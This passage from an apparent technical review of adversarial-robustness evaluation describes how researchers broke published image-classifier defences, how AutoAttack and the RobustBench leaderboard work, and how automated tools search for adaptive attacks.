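$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Images on the line near $x'$ resist noise but lie too far from the boundary, while those close to the boundary fail the noise test. A point in between often passes both tests. Every point on the line is within the allowed change because both ends are.

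Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack for each value. It also missed some successes, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search solved both problems. If the image is too far from the boundary, the search moves towards $x$, and if the image is too sensitive to noise, it moves towards $x'$. Fourteen halvings give a finer spacing than 0.0001. If an image fails both tests, the search starts again with a new $x'$.

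Accuracy fell below 1% on both ImageNet and small colour images, and the detector flagged none of the attacks.

### The other ten

The table groups the other defences by the main insight the team needed to break each one. The measures and bounds differ, so the rows do not form a ranking. Percentages are robust accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Insight | Defence | How it works | Original result | Result of the new attack |
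|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard attack properly | Ensemble Diversity | combines models trained to differ in their predictions | 48.4% | 0% |
| | EMPIR | takes a vote between models of different numerical precision | 13.5% at a bound of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Include the whole defence in the gradient | Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | compresses the image first | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | a median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
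| | Mixup Inference | averages predictions over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| | ME-Net | deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% |
| Match the loss to the goal | Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | picks the class with the nearest target point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| | Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | gives each class its own detector | 30% | 11% |
| | Temporal Dependency | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | attacks often failed even with no limit on the change | every attack succeeds, with changes slightly larger than for an undefended model |
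| Imitate a genuine input | The Odds are Odd | checks how noise affects the scores | detected 71.4% of attacks | detects none |
| | Generative Classifiers | scores each class by how well it explains the image | above 0% even at three times the usual bound | 1% |

Some defences kept part of their accuracy after being broken. Mixup Inference kept 43.9%, but this comes from the underlying model, which scores 42.5% on its own. The team could not get ME-Net's accuracy below 10%, even after removing the preprocessing, and concluded that training on damaged images makes a network somewhat more robust.

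### Recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues drew one general rule from the thirteen cases, which was to keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent. Each extra term is another place for a mistake. They also list six more specific themes:

1. Attack the full defence, or a function close to it, including any preprocessing.
2. Find the parts that matter most and aim at those.
3. Change the objective if another is easier to optimise. It may help to aim at one wrong class at a time, or to copy a real image's internal features.
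4. Make sure the loss is consistent, so that a higher loss always means a stronger attack.
5. Try different ways of optimising the loss, with enough steps and restarts.
6. When combining a defence with training on adversarial examples, generate those examples with an attack that works on that defence.

Ignoring a defence's randomness during training can make a model less robust. ME-Net's designers trained one version on examples from an attack that did not average over the random deletions. That version kept 32% accuracy against the team's attack, less than the same training achieves without ME-Net.

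### Which steps look mechanical

Breaking Ensemble Diversity took almost no insight, and a program could have done all of it. The defence's designers had run PGD for ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image cut it to 7%, and a different published attack then broke the defence completely.

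A program could also try the known repairs one by one and keep those that lower accuracy. It could average the gradient over random choices, as the team did for Mixup Inference and ME-Net, or estimate it from nearby points, as for k-Winners Take All. Removing the sigmoid in the Error Correcting Codes defence is simple once someone has identified it as the problem, and a program could flag the impossible 40% beforehand. For Generative Classifiers, a program could compare the four terms that make up each class's score, as the team did to find that only one varied much between classes.

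The attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is harder to automate. In one version of the defence, each class has a detector and the highest score decides the answer. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the detectors give 5 for the true class and 3 and 1 for two others. An attack that changes these to 9, 7 and 5 has raised its loss from 3 to 7 without changing the answer. Tuning the attack doesn't fix this, because the loss leaves out the true class's score. The team instead maximised the gap between the score of a chosen wrong class and the highest score among the other classes, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. A program might detect that the loss was rising while the answers stayed the same, but it would still need a better loss.

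The Odds are Odd detects attacks with a statistic that the team split algebraically into two parts. One part grows when noise changes the model's answer, and the other grows when the model is overconfident. PGD makes images that raise the confidence part, while attacks that seek the smallest change make images that raise the noise part. The team kept both parts normal by making images that copy the model's scores for a genuine image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of these images, and none once the team also averaged over the noise.

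Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how many of the thirteen defences needed a careful adaptive attack, given that tuning PGD had broken so many. A rough answer is that breaking the five defences that include a detector depended most on understanding what the defence computes. Breaking the other eight looks largely mechanical, at least in hindsight.

But the work was harder than it looks in hindsight. The designers of Mixup Inference knew they had to deal with randomness, but they averaged finished adversarial images instead of gradients. Trial and error also takes longer when a defence is slow. One version of ME-Net needs about a second per image, so the team tried only its best existing attack on it.

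### Whether attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They add that no automated tool, however sophisticated, will ever evaluate a defence comprehensively. As evidence they cite AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) present in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that the team broke completely. Evaluators also cannot apply it directly to detectors.

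The conclusion does not follow from the evidence, because a program may be able to choose the right strategy for each defence even if no single strategy is enough. For example, no single shift decodes every version of the letter-shifting cipher from the first section, but a program that tries all 25 shifts breaks every version. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. This definition does not require a person to construct the attack, so one that a program picks or writes after reading the defence would qualify.

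The team's other argument is an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This includes programs that choose between strategies, since a designer can look for a defence that the program handles badly. For example, a designer can defeat the program that tries 25 shifts by scrambling the alphabet instead of shifting it. But the same is true of human attackers, whose time and ideas are also limited.

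Taken literally, the theorem also fails for exhaustive search. At the usual bound, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can take at most 17 settings, so there are at most $17^{3072}$ allowed images, or about $10^{3780}$. A program that checked them all would find an adversarial example for any deterministic classifier that has one. No computer could ever do this, so the real limit is computation, and the thirteen cases do not establish how much of it a cleverer search would need.

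There is still a good reason not to rely on one tool. If reviewers accepted any defence that a well-known program failed to break, designers could keep adjusting their defences until the program failed, even without meaning to cheat. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to treat earlier attacks, including their own, only as a sanity check.

They also partly weaken their own claim by saying that they needed no new techniques to build better attacks on all thirteen defences. The difficulty was in choosing and combining known ones, which is a natural task for a search program, and other researchers soon built tools that do it. Carlini and Tramèr later helped to create AutoAdvExBench, which measures how well language-model agents break published image defences, so they now appear to regard automation as a question to test by experiment.

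## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks run on every defence

Several of the thirteen defences in the previous section had passed their original tests because their designers ran PGD with too few steps, a bad step size or an unsuitable loss. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen built AutoAttack, which makes these choices for the evaluator. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* describes the tool, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

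### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and each one gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss;
2. APGD with a new loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again for nine wrong classes;
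4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may run the model up to 5,000 times per image.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations, so an image on which every attack fails has been through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, as recommended in the 2019 guidelines.

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. If the step is too large, the search jumps over good points, and if it is too small, the search barely moves. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer added little.

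APGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check raised the loss. At the first check, that means fewer than 17 of the 22 iterations. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

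On the linear model from the first section, APGD's first step would move every coordinate to the edge of its range, giving $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$ and changing the model's answer. PGD with steps of 0.04 needed three steps to change it.

APGD would stay at its starting point on the version that rounds its inputs, just as PGD did. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. In the three-coordinate example, a random search could try the corners of the allowed box around the input, and one of the eight corners would fool the rounded model.

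### A loss that ignores scale

The second version of APGD repairs a problem with cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. If $y$ is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the logits are (10, 8, 5) and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.88, so the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives (1000, 800, 500). This doesn't change the model's answer for any image, but it lowers the second class's probability to about $10^{-87}$. Rounding then erases the gradient, as in the Error Correcting Codes defence, because the computer stores that probability as zero and $p_y$ as exactly 1, which makes every term zero.

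Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides one gap between logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$ for the first set of logits and $-(1000-800)/(1000-500) = -0.4$ for the second. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes neither the loss nor its gradient. DLR is positive only when the model answers wrongly, so an attack that increases it moves towards an adversarial example. AutoAttack uses a variant that compares the correct class with one chosen wrong class.

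The problem occurs in published defences such as Controlling Neural Level Sets (NeurIPS 2019), which classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. With DLR, accuracy fell to 41.2%.

Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under APGD with DLR. The problem with cross-entropy also appears in later work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers that read ballot papers, reports that APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one network's accuracy to zero even when it could change every pixel to any value.

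### The first evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent conference papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, and most of the smaller gaps were a few points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which the model's designers had measured with an attack restarted 180 times.

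The table shows robust accuracy under each attack alone and under all four together. The model in the last row is for handwritten digits, with a bound of 0.3, and the others are for small colour images, with a bound of about 0.031.

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
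| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-Winners Take All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, colour images | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

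APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any model, while each of the other attacks was at least 59 points behind on at least one. For example, FAB did not fool k-Winners Take All on any image the model had classified correctly, while Square Attack cut the model's accuracy to 20.4%. On all nine digit models, Square Attack did at least as well as any of the gradient attacks.

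AutoAttack needed changes to test nine randomised models. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and evaluated each change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that noise can undo the misclassification. Accuracy fell below the claimed figure for all nine models, and by more than 10 percentage points for seven.

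### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that helped make AutoAttack a common yardstick. The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack on models that other researchers submit, and anyone can repeat the test with a few lines of code. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

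To keep the results reliable, the maintainers accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- their gradients are not zero in general, which rules out defences that round their inputs;
- they always give the same output for the same input, which rules out randomised defences;
- they do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, which rules out many methods that clean the image first.

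Croce and colleagues say defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and offer to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence. Submitters must publish a paper and share their trained model, though the maintainers may temporarily list a model that hasn't been shared as "unverified".

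AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some models that meet all three conditions. On k-Winners Take All, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, a sign of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. When the maintainers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable. The leaderboard also has a "best known" column for cases where another attack has done better than AutoAttack.

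In April 2026, the main RobustBench table had 99 entries, none from later than 2024. It covers the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. The leading model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about eight points above the best model from 2020 (65.87%), and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

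For 16 of the 99 rows, another attack has beaten AutoAttack. In 11 of those, the difference is at most 0.13 points, which suggests AutoAttack is close to the best available attack on ordinary networks trained on adversarial examples. For the other 83 rows the two columns agree, but that may only mean nobody has tried another attack.

### Defences that compute while they classify

The third entry rule excludes test-time defences, which alter the image or the model by running an optimisation for each input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, built separate attacks for nine of them and found that the reported robustness of all nine was too high. The table gives the results for six, with the accuracy of the model that each defence was meant to improve. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

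| Defence | What it does to each input | Claimed | Measured in 2022 | Underlying model alone | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | passes its features through an equation solver | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 |
| Anti-adversaries | changes the image to raise the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 |
| AID-purifier | changes the image until a second network rates it clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 |
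| Reversal with natural supervision | undoes changes that disturb the image's expected structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 |
| Self-supervised purification | changes the image until two altered copies get similar scores | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 |
| Score-based purification | adds noise and then removes it in steps | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 |

Four of the nine defences made a robust model slightly weaker, and three of those four are in the table.

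Some of the inflated claims came from how evaluators used AutoAttack. They attacked the underlying model and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default, because its own scoring doesn't need the altered image from a failed attempt. Stable Neural ODE's underlying model withstood the attack on 53.9% of the images, so more than half of the images used to test the defence were unaltered. The defence's accuracy on this set was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues then used APGD to raise the loss on every image and kept the result whether or not it fooled the underlying model. On these images, the defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

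The Anti-adversaries defence affects Square Attack as well as the gradient attacks. It pushes the model towards high confidence almost everywhere, so small changes to the image hardly alter the scores that Square Attack relies on. But the added confidence does not change the model's answer, and an attack that uses only the final label gave 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The most effective attack differed between defences, but each combined known techniques such as APGD, BPDA and averaging. Croce and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was finding the right combination for each defence. Other tools try to do this by automated search.

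Randomness alone does not always stop AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that picks one of several varied networks at random for each run. Standard PGD gave misleading results against it, but AutoAttack remained effective.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines randomness with a way of merging predictions that blocks gradients. Its reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without any training on adversarial examples. These results matched the top three models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and beat the best on CIFAR-100 by about five points. With some training on adversarial examples, the figures rose to 78% and 51%.

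The defence makes copies of the image at four resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts to each, and gives them all to one network. It also attaches a classifier to each of several layers in the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may not change the predictions from earlier layers. A procedure called CrossMax then merges the classifiers' scores.

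Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 12). Averaging gives 2 for dog and about 4.7 for car, so one badly fooled layer changes the answer to "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest score for each class, which is zero for both. One version then takes the median for each class, 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer stays "dog". The designers took the idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

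The same feature makes the gradient misleading, because a median depends on only one layer at a time, and which layer that is can change as soon as the attacker alters the image.

One experiment also gave reason to trust the defence. When its designers optimised an image so that the model would assign it to a given class, the result contained features that people could recognise. Robust models often have this property, and the designers proposed that models with it will usually be robust.

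In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it. The group included Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, as well as Carlini and Tramèr. The table shows how robust accuracy fell as they added each change.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
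| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more averaging, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because it took more steps, which helped it cope with the noise. The adapted APGD reached 13.8% and 15.9% on its own, using the same copy of the network and averaging 100 gradients at each step. APGD could therefore break the defence, but only after someone removed CrossMax.

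These results come from 100 test images per dataset and varied by two or three points between runs. The tested models were trained with the public code. The models behind the 72% claim were larger and trained for longer, and their designers had not released them. Still, a 51-point drop is hard to attribute to model size.

The first version of this attack had a serious error. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it and began saving the finished images to disk and using a separate program to check them against the original photographs and the original defence.

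### Have designers fitted their defences to the test?

A designer can fit a defence to a known test just by choosing between versions. Suppose the designer tries ten versions, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and masked gradients cause AutoAttack to overstate their accuracy by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 points. If the designer publishes the version with the best score, its claimed accuracy will be 59%, though it is no more robust than the others. When Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, they noted this danger and invited outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular entries.

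The best evidence comes from MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE, which were added to models already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values, and Stable Neural ODE appeared in the test-time study above. For each addition, RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and a lower result from an attack that accounts for the addition.

| Addition and dataset | Original model, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
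|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (leading model) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another model) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition raised the AutoAttack score by one to five points, but the other attack brought accuracy below that of the original model. The model in the first row would rank first on its AutoAttack score alone, but the leaderboard puts it second because it ranks models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack.

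The four cases show that a change can improve the score without improving the model, but not how the designers arrived at that change. AutoAttack also overstates the robustness of k-Winners Take All, which was published before the tool existed, so a high score alone does not show that a defence was fitted to the tool. Another addition on the leaderboard, MixedNUTS, lost only 0.37 points when its designers tested it with an adapted version of AutoAttack. The strongest entries are mostly large networks trained on adversarial examples, and other attacks have barely lowered their scores.

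Fitting is a reason to distrust high scores, but low scores remain useful, because an adversarial example that AutoAttack finds within the bound is valid however many designers have studied the tool. The maintainers of RobustBench defend a standard test by arguing that attacks designed for each defence take a great deal of time and cannot be standardised. AutoAttack cut more than 10 points from the scores of 13 of the 49 deterministic models, and nobody had to work out how those defences functioned. Even on k-Winners Take All, where AutoAttack did not lower accuracy far enough, it removed 34 of the 45 points that the maintainers eventually subtracted from the claimed accuracy.

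## Searching automatically for an attack that fits the defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks against every defence, so people had to alter "Ensemble everything everywhere" by hand before APGD could break it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that makes such changes automatically. A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

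Yao and colleagues observed that experts build adaptive attacks from reusable parts. These experts tune the settings of a known attack, remove or replace whatever blocks the gradient, and choose a better loss. A program can try combinations of these parts and keep the one that fools the model most often. Yao and colleagues claim to automate only this trial and error, leaving people to invent new parts.

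### What the tool can change

The tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, can read the model's full sequence of operations but doesn't know how anyone trained it. It chooses among three kinds of part:

- **Changes to the network.** The tool can remove any step whose input and output have the same shape. It can also apply BPDA, with three possible stand-ins for the backward pass. One passes its input through unchanged, and the other two are small networks, with one and two layers, that the tool trains to imitate the real step.
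- **The loss.** There are five formulas, including cross-entropy and DLR. Another, the hinge loss, is the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. The attack can aim at a particular class or at any wrong answer, and can use raw scores or probabilities.
- **The attack and its settings.** The eight attacks include PGD, the attacks in AutoAttack, and NES, which estimates a slope from random nearby points. PGD, for example, can take 20 to 200 steps.

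The tool uses the altered network only to produce candidate images, then tests them on the original network. For the rounded model from the first section, it could remove the rounding and run APGD, whose first step gives $(0.5, 0.3, 0.0)$. The original model also misclassifies that input, so the attack counts as a success.

Yao and colleagues kept old, weak attacks and odd combinations, such as applying a loss designed for raw scores to probabilities. They wanted to find out what works by searching instead of relying on their own expectations.

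### Following the search through one defence

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off values, so the tool can't remove the encoding and has to find a substitute for it.

The tool tries each stand-in with a default attack, APGD with cross-entropy, and measures the model's remaining accuracy. In a separate comparison using 50 iterations of this attack, accuracy was 18.5% with the stand-in that changes nothing, 8.9% with the one-layer network and 3.7% with the two-layer network. The encoding is not linear, and only the two-layer network, which the tool keeps, can approximate it.

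Next it searches for an attack on the altered network. It tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, using the results so far to choose which to try next. It then runs the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, and keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attack runs, each on one image, whereas testing all 64 combinations on the full set of 10,000 images would take 640,000. If two combinations fool the model equally often, a cross-entropy term in the score breaks the tie.

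The tool repeats the search twice more, each time using only images that the attacks chosen so far have failed on. For thermometer encoding, it chose APGD all three times, first with the hinge loss, then with DLR and then with a form of cross-entropy. Together, the three attacks reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.96%. AutoAttack reduced it to 2.29%, but its gradient attacks would have failed if Yao and colleagues had not added BPDA to AutoAttack.

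Each attack also has a time limit, between half a second and three seconds per image depending on the model, and the tool rejects any combination that exceeds it. Yao and colleagues calculate that the search can take at most 4/3 of the time allowed for running the final attacks. In practice the final attacks often finish well within their limit, so the search takes up most of the total time. For thermometer encoding, the search took 116 minutes and the attacks it found took seven.

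### Results on 24 models

The tool found "3.0%-50.8% additional adversarial examples" on ten of 24 models. These figures are percentage points of robust accuracy. The table gives some of the results, all for small colour images. The bound is 4/255 for the first four rows and about 8/255 for the rest. Times are in minutes.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the searched attack | AutoAttack's running time | Searched attack's running time | Search time |
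|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2.29% | 1.96% | 9 | 7 | 116 |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 | 17 | 99 |
| k-Winners Take All, trained on adversarial examples | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| The same, with 30 seconds per image | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| A top RobustBench model | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
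| The same, with eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 | 56 | 502 |

The two largest gains needed more computation than the tool's normal settings allow. Under the normal settings, the tool beat AutoAttack by at least three points on nine models, and the largest gain was 38.1 points. On the other 14 models in the headline count, its results ranged from 0.68 points better than AutoAttack to 0.37 points worse.

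Yao and colleagues report that on those 14 models the attacks they found typically run twice as fast as AutoAttack, but that comparison excludes the time spent searching for them. With the search included, the tool took longer than AutoAttack on every model, from 1.2 to 22 times as long under normal settings. The faster attack is useful mainly to someone who will run it many times.

The gains were mostly on defences that add something unusual to the model. On five leading RobustBench models, which rely on training with adversarial examples, the two tools never differed by more than 0.08 points. Three of the ten large gains came from models that Yao and colleagues had assembled themselves by adding known obstacles to existing classifiers. To one classifier they added JPEG compression and a "reverse sigmoid" layer that distorts the model's scores. AutoAttack measured 15.27% accuracy on the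 resulting model. The search tool removed both additions and measured 5.24%, almost the same as the 5.16% it had measured on the original classifier. The lower figure is right, since the additions gave no real protection, but a model assembled this way is an easier test than a defence that someone else designed.

### How it compares with experts

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke are among the 24 models: k-Winners Take All, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, and Ensemble Diversity.

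k-Winners Take All shows how the time limit can hide a successful attack. Experts had broken it with an attack like NES. With one second per image, NES was too slow and the tool left 63.56% accuracy. With 30 seconds, it chose NES and accuracy fell to 17.70%, at a cost of nearly 64 hours for the search and the attack together. Even then, the settings allowed at most 4,000 random points at each of 80 steps, or 320,000 runs of the model per image, about a sixth of what Tramèr and colleagues had used.

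On another k-Winners Take All model, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the list to see whether the tool would work without the experts' method. It found three versions of Square Attack that cut accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the experts' attack.

The experts' attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength searched along the line between two images, which the tool could not do. The tool instead chose PGD with a loss that only lowers the score of the correct class. This reduced accuracy to 3.07%, compared with 0% for the experts' attack. Yao and colleagues explain that the tool's fairly weak attack works because it avoids making the classifier overconfident, and overconfidence would trigger the detector. The tool chose the attack because it scored well when tried, without using this reasoning.

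The comparison for Ensemble Diversity is less direct because Yao and colleagues tested it with added obstacles, including JPEG compression and random rotation. The tool removed these and reduced accuracy to 3.94%, while the experts had reduced it to zero on the original defence.

The tool therefore came close to the experts on these defences without beating them. On confidence-calibrated training, however, it beat the designers' own attack. This defence teaches a model to give low confidence on altered images, so that a detector can reject them. The designers' attack left 36.9% accuracy, or 31.6% when combined with gradient-free attacks. The tool left 39.54% with its usual three attacks and 26.87% with eight. One of the attacks it selected was APGD with the hinge loss on probabilities, which pushes one wrong class well above the rest and so makes the model confident in a wrong answer, a goal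 the designers had pursued by hand.

Some of this success was to be expected, because Yao and colleagues assembled their list of parts by studying published attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues. The success still weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some steps that took insight in 2020 were ordinary options on the list a year later, such as a loss for matching the model's scores on a genuine image, which Tramèr and colleagues used to get past The Odds are Odd.

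### A list that people have to write

The tool can only recombine the parts on its list. When Yao and colleagues removed the choice of loss, the attacks became three points weaker on average. Tuning the settings of four older attacks made them 5.5 points stronger than the best of the four with its default settings. The search method mattered less. Choosing combinations at random gave results only 1.3 points worse on average, and halving the number of images in the search raised average robust accuracy from 9.96% to 10.12%. A better search of the same list would probably strengthen the attacks only a little, while leaving a useful part off the list could weaken them much more.

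The tool can fail if it lacks a necessary part, for example when the defence includes a detector. None of the attacks on the list accounts for the detector when changing an image. The tool counts an image as a success if it fools the classifier and the detector accepts it. This works when some standard attack happens to produce images that the detector misses. If the detector catches everything that the standard attacks produce, every combination has a success rate of zero, and the tie-breaker does not help because it measures only the classifier's loss. Carlini and Wagner handled such cases by writing a new loss for each detector, which the tool cannot do.

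A search can also stall when each of two obstacles hides the benefit of removing the other. On the model with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid, the three stand-ins for JPEG left accuracies of 84.0%, 84.9% and 86.2% in the comparison that used the default attack. All three look like failures, probably because the reverse sigmoid was still blocking the gradient. The tool solved this case because it also tests the removal of layers. With more obstacles, or one that it could not remove, it might never find an improvement to build on.

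Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the list will always be incomplete and that experts will still have to design new types of attack. They also note that the tool starts from scratch on each model. Language models that write their own attack code do not need a fixed list. Carlini and colleagues found it most effective to have the language model implement a standard attack and then improve it by testing it against the defence.

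### Other tools, and why AutoAttack remained the standard

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), published two months before the paper by Yao and colleagues, introduced a search over chains of attacks, in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. For the usual limit on pixel changes, each position in the chain can hold one of six attacks or none, with eight possible bounds and eight numbers of steps. A chain of three therefore has $(7 \times 8 \times 8)^3$, or about 90 million, possible forms. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mixes and alters the best chains, favouring those that fool the model with few gradient computations. The search takes three days on one graphics card.

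On seven models for small colour images, the chains lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.87 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On two models for ImageNet photographs, the difference was about two points. Most of the benefit did not depend on fitting the chain to the defence, because a chain found on one model and reused on the others did nearly as well as a separate search for each. However, Mao and colleagues warn that chains may not always transfer between defences.

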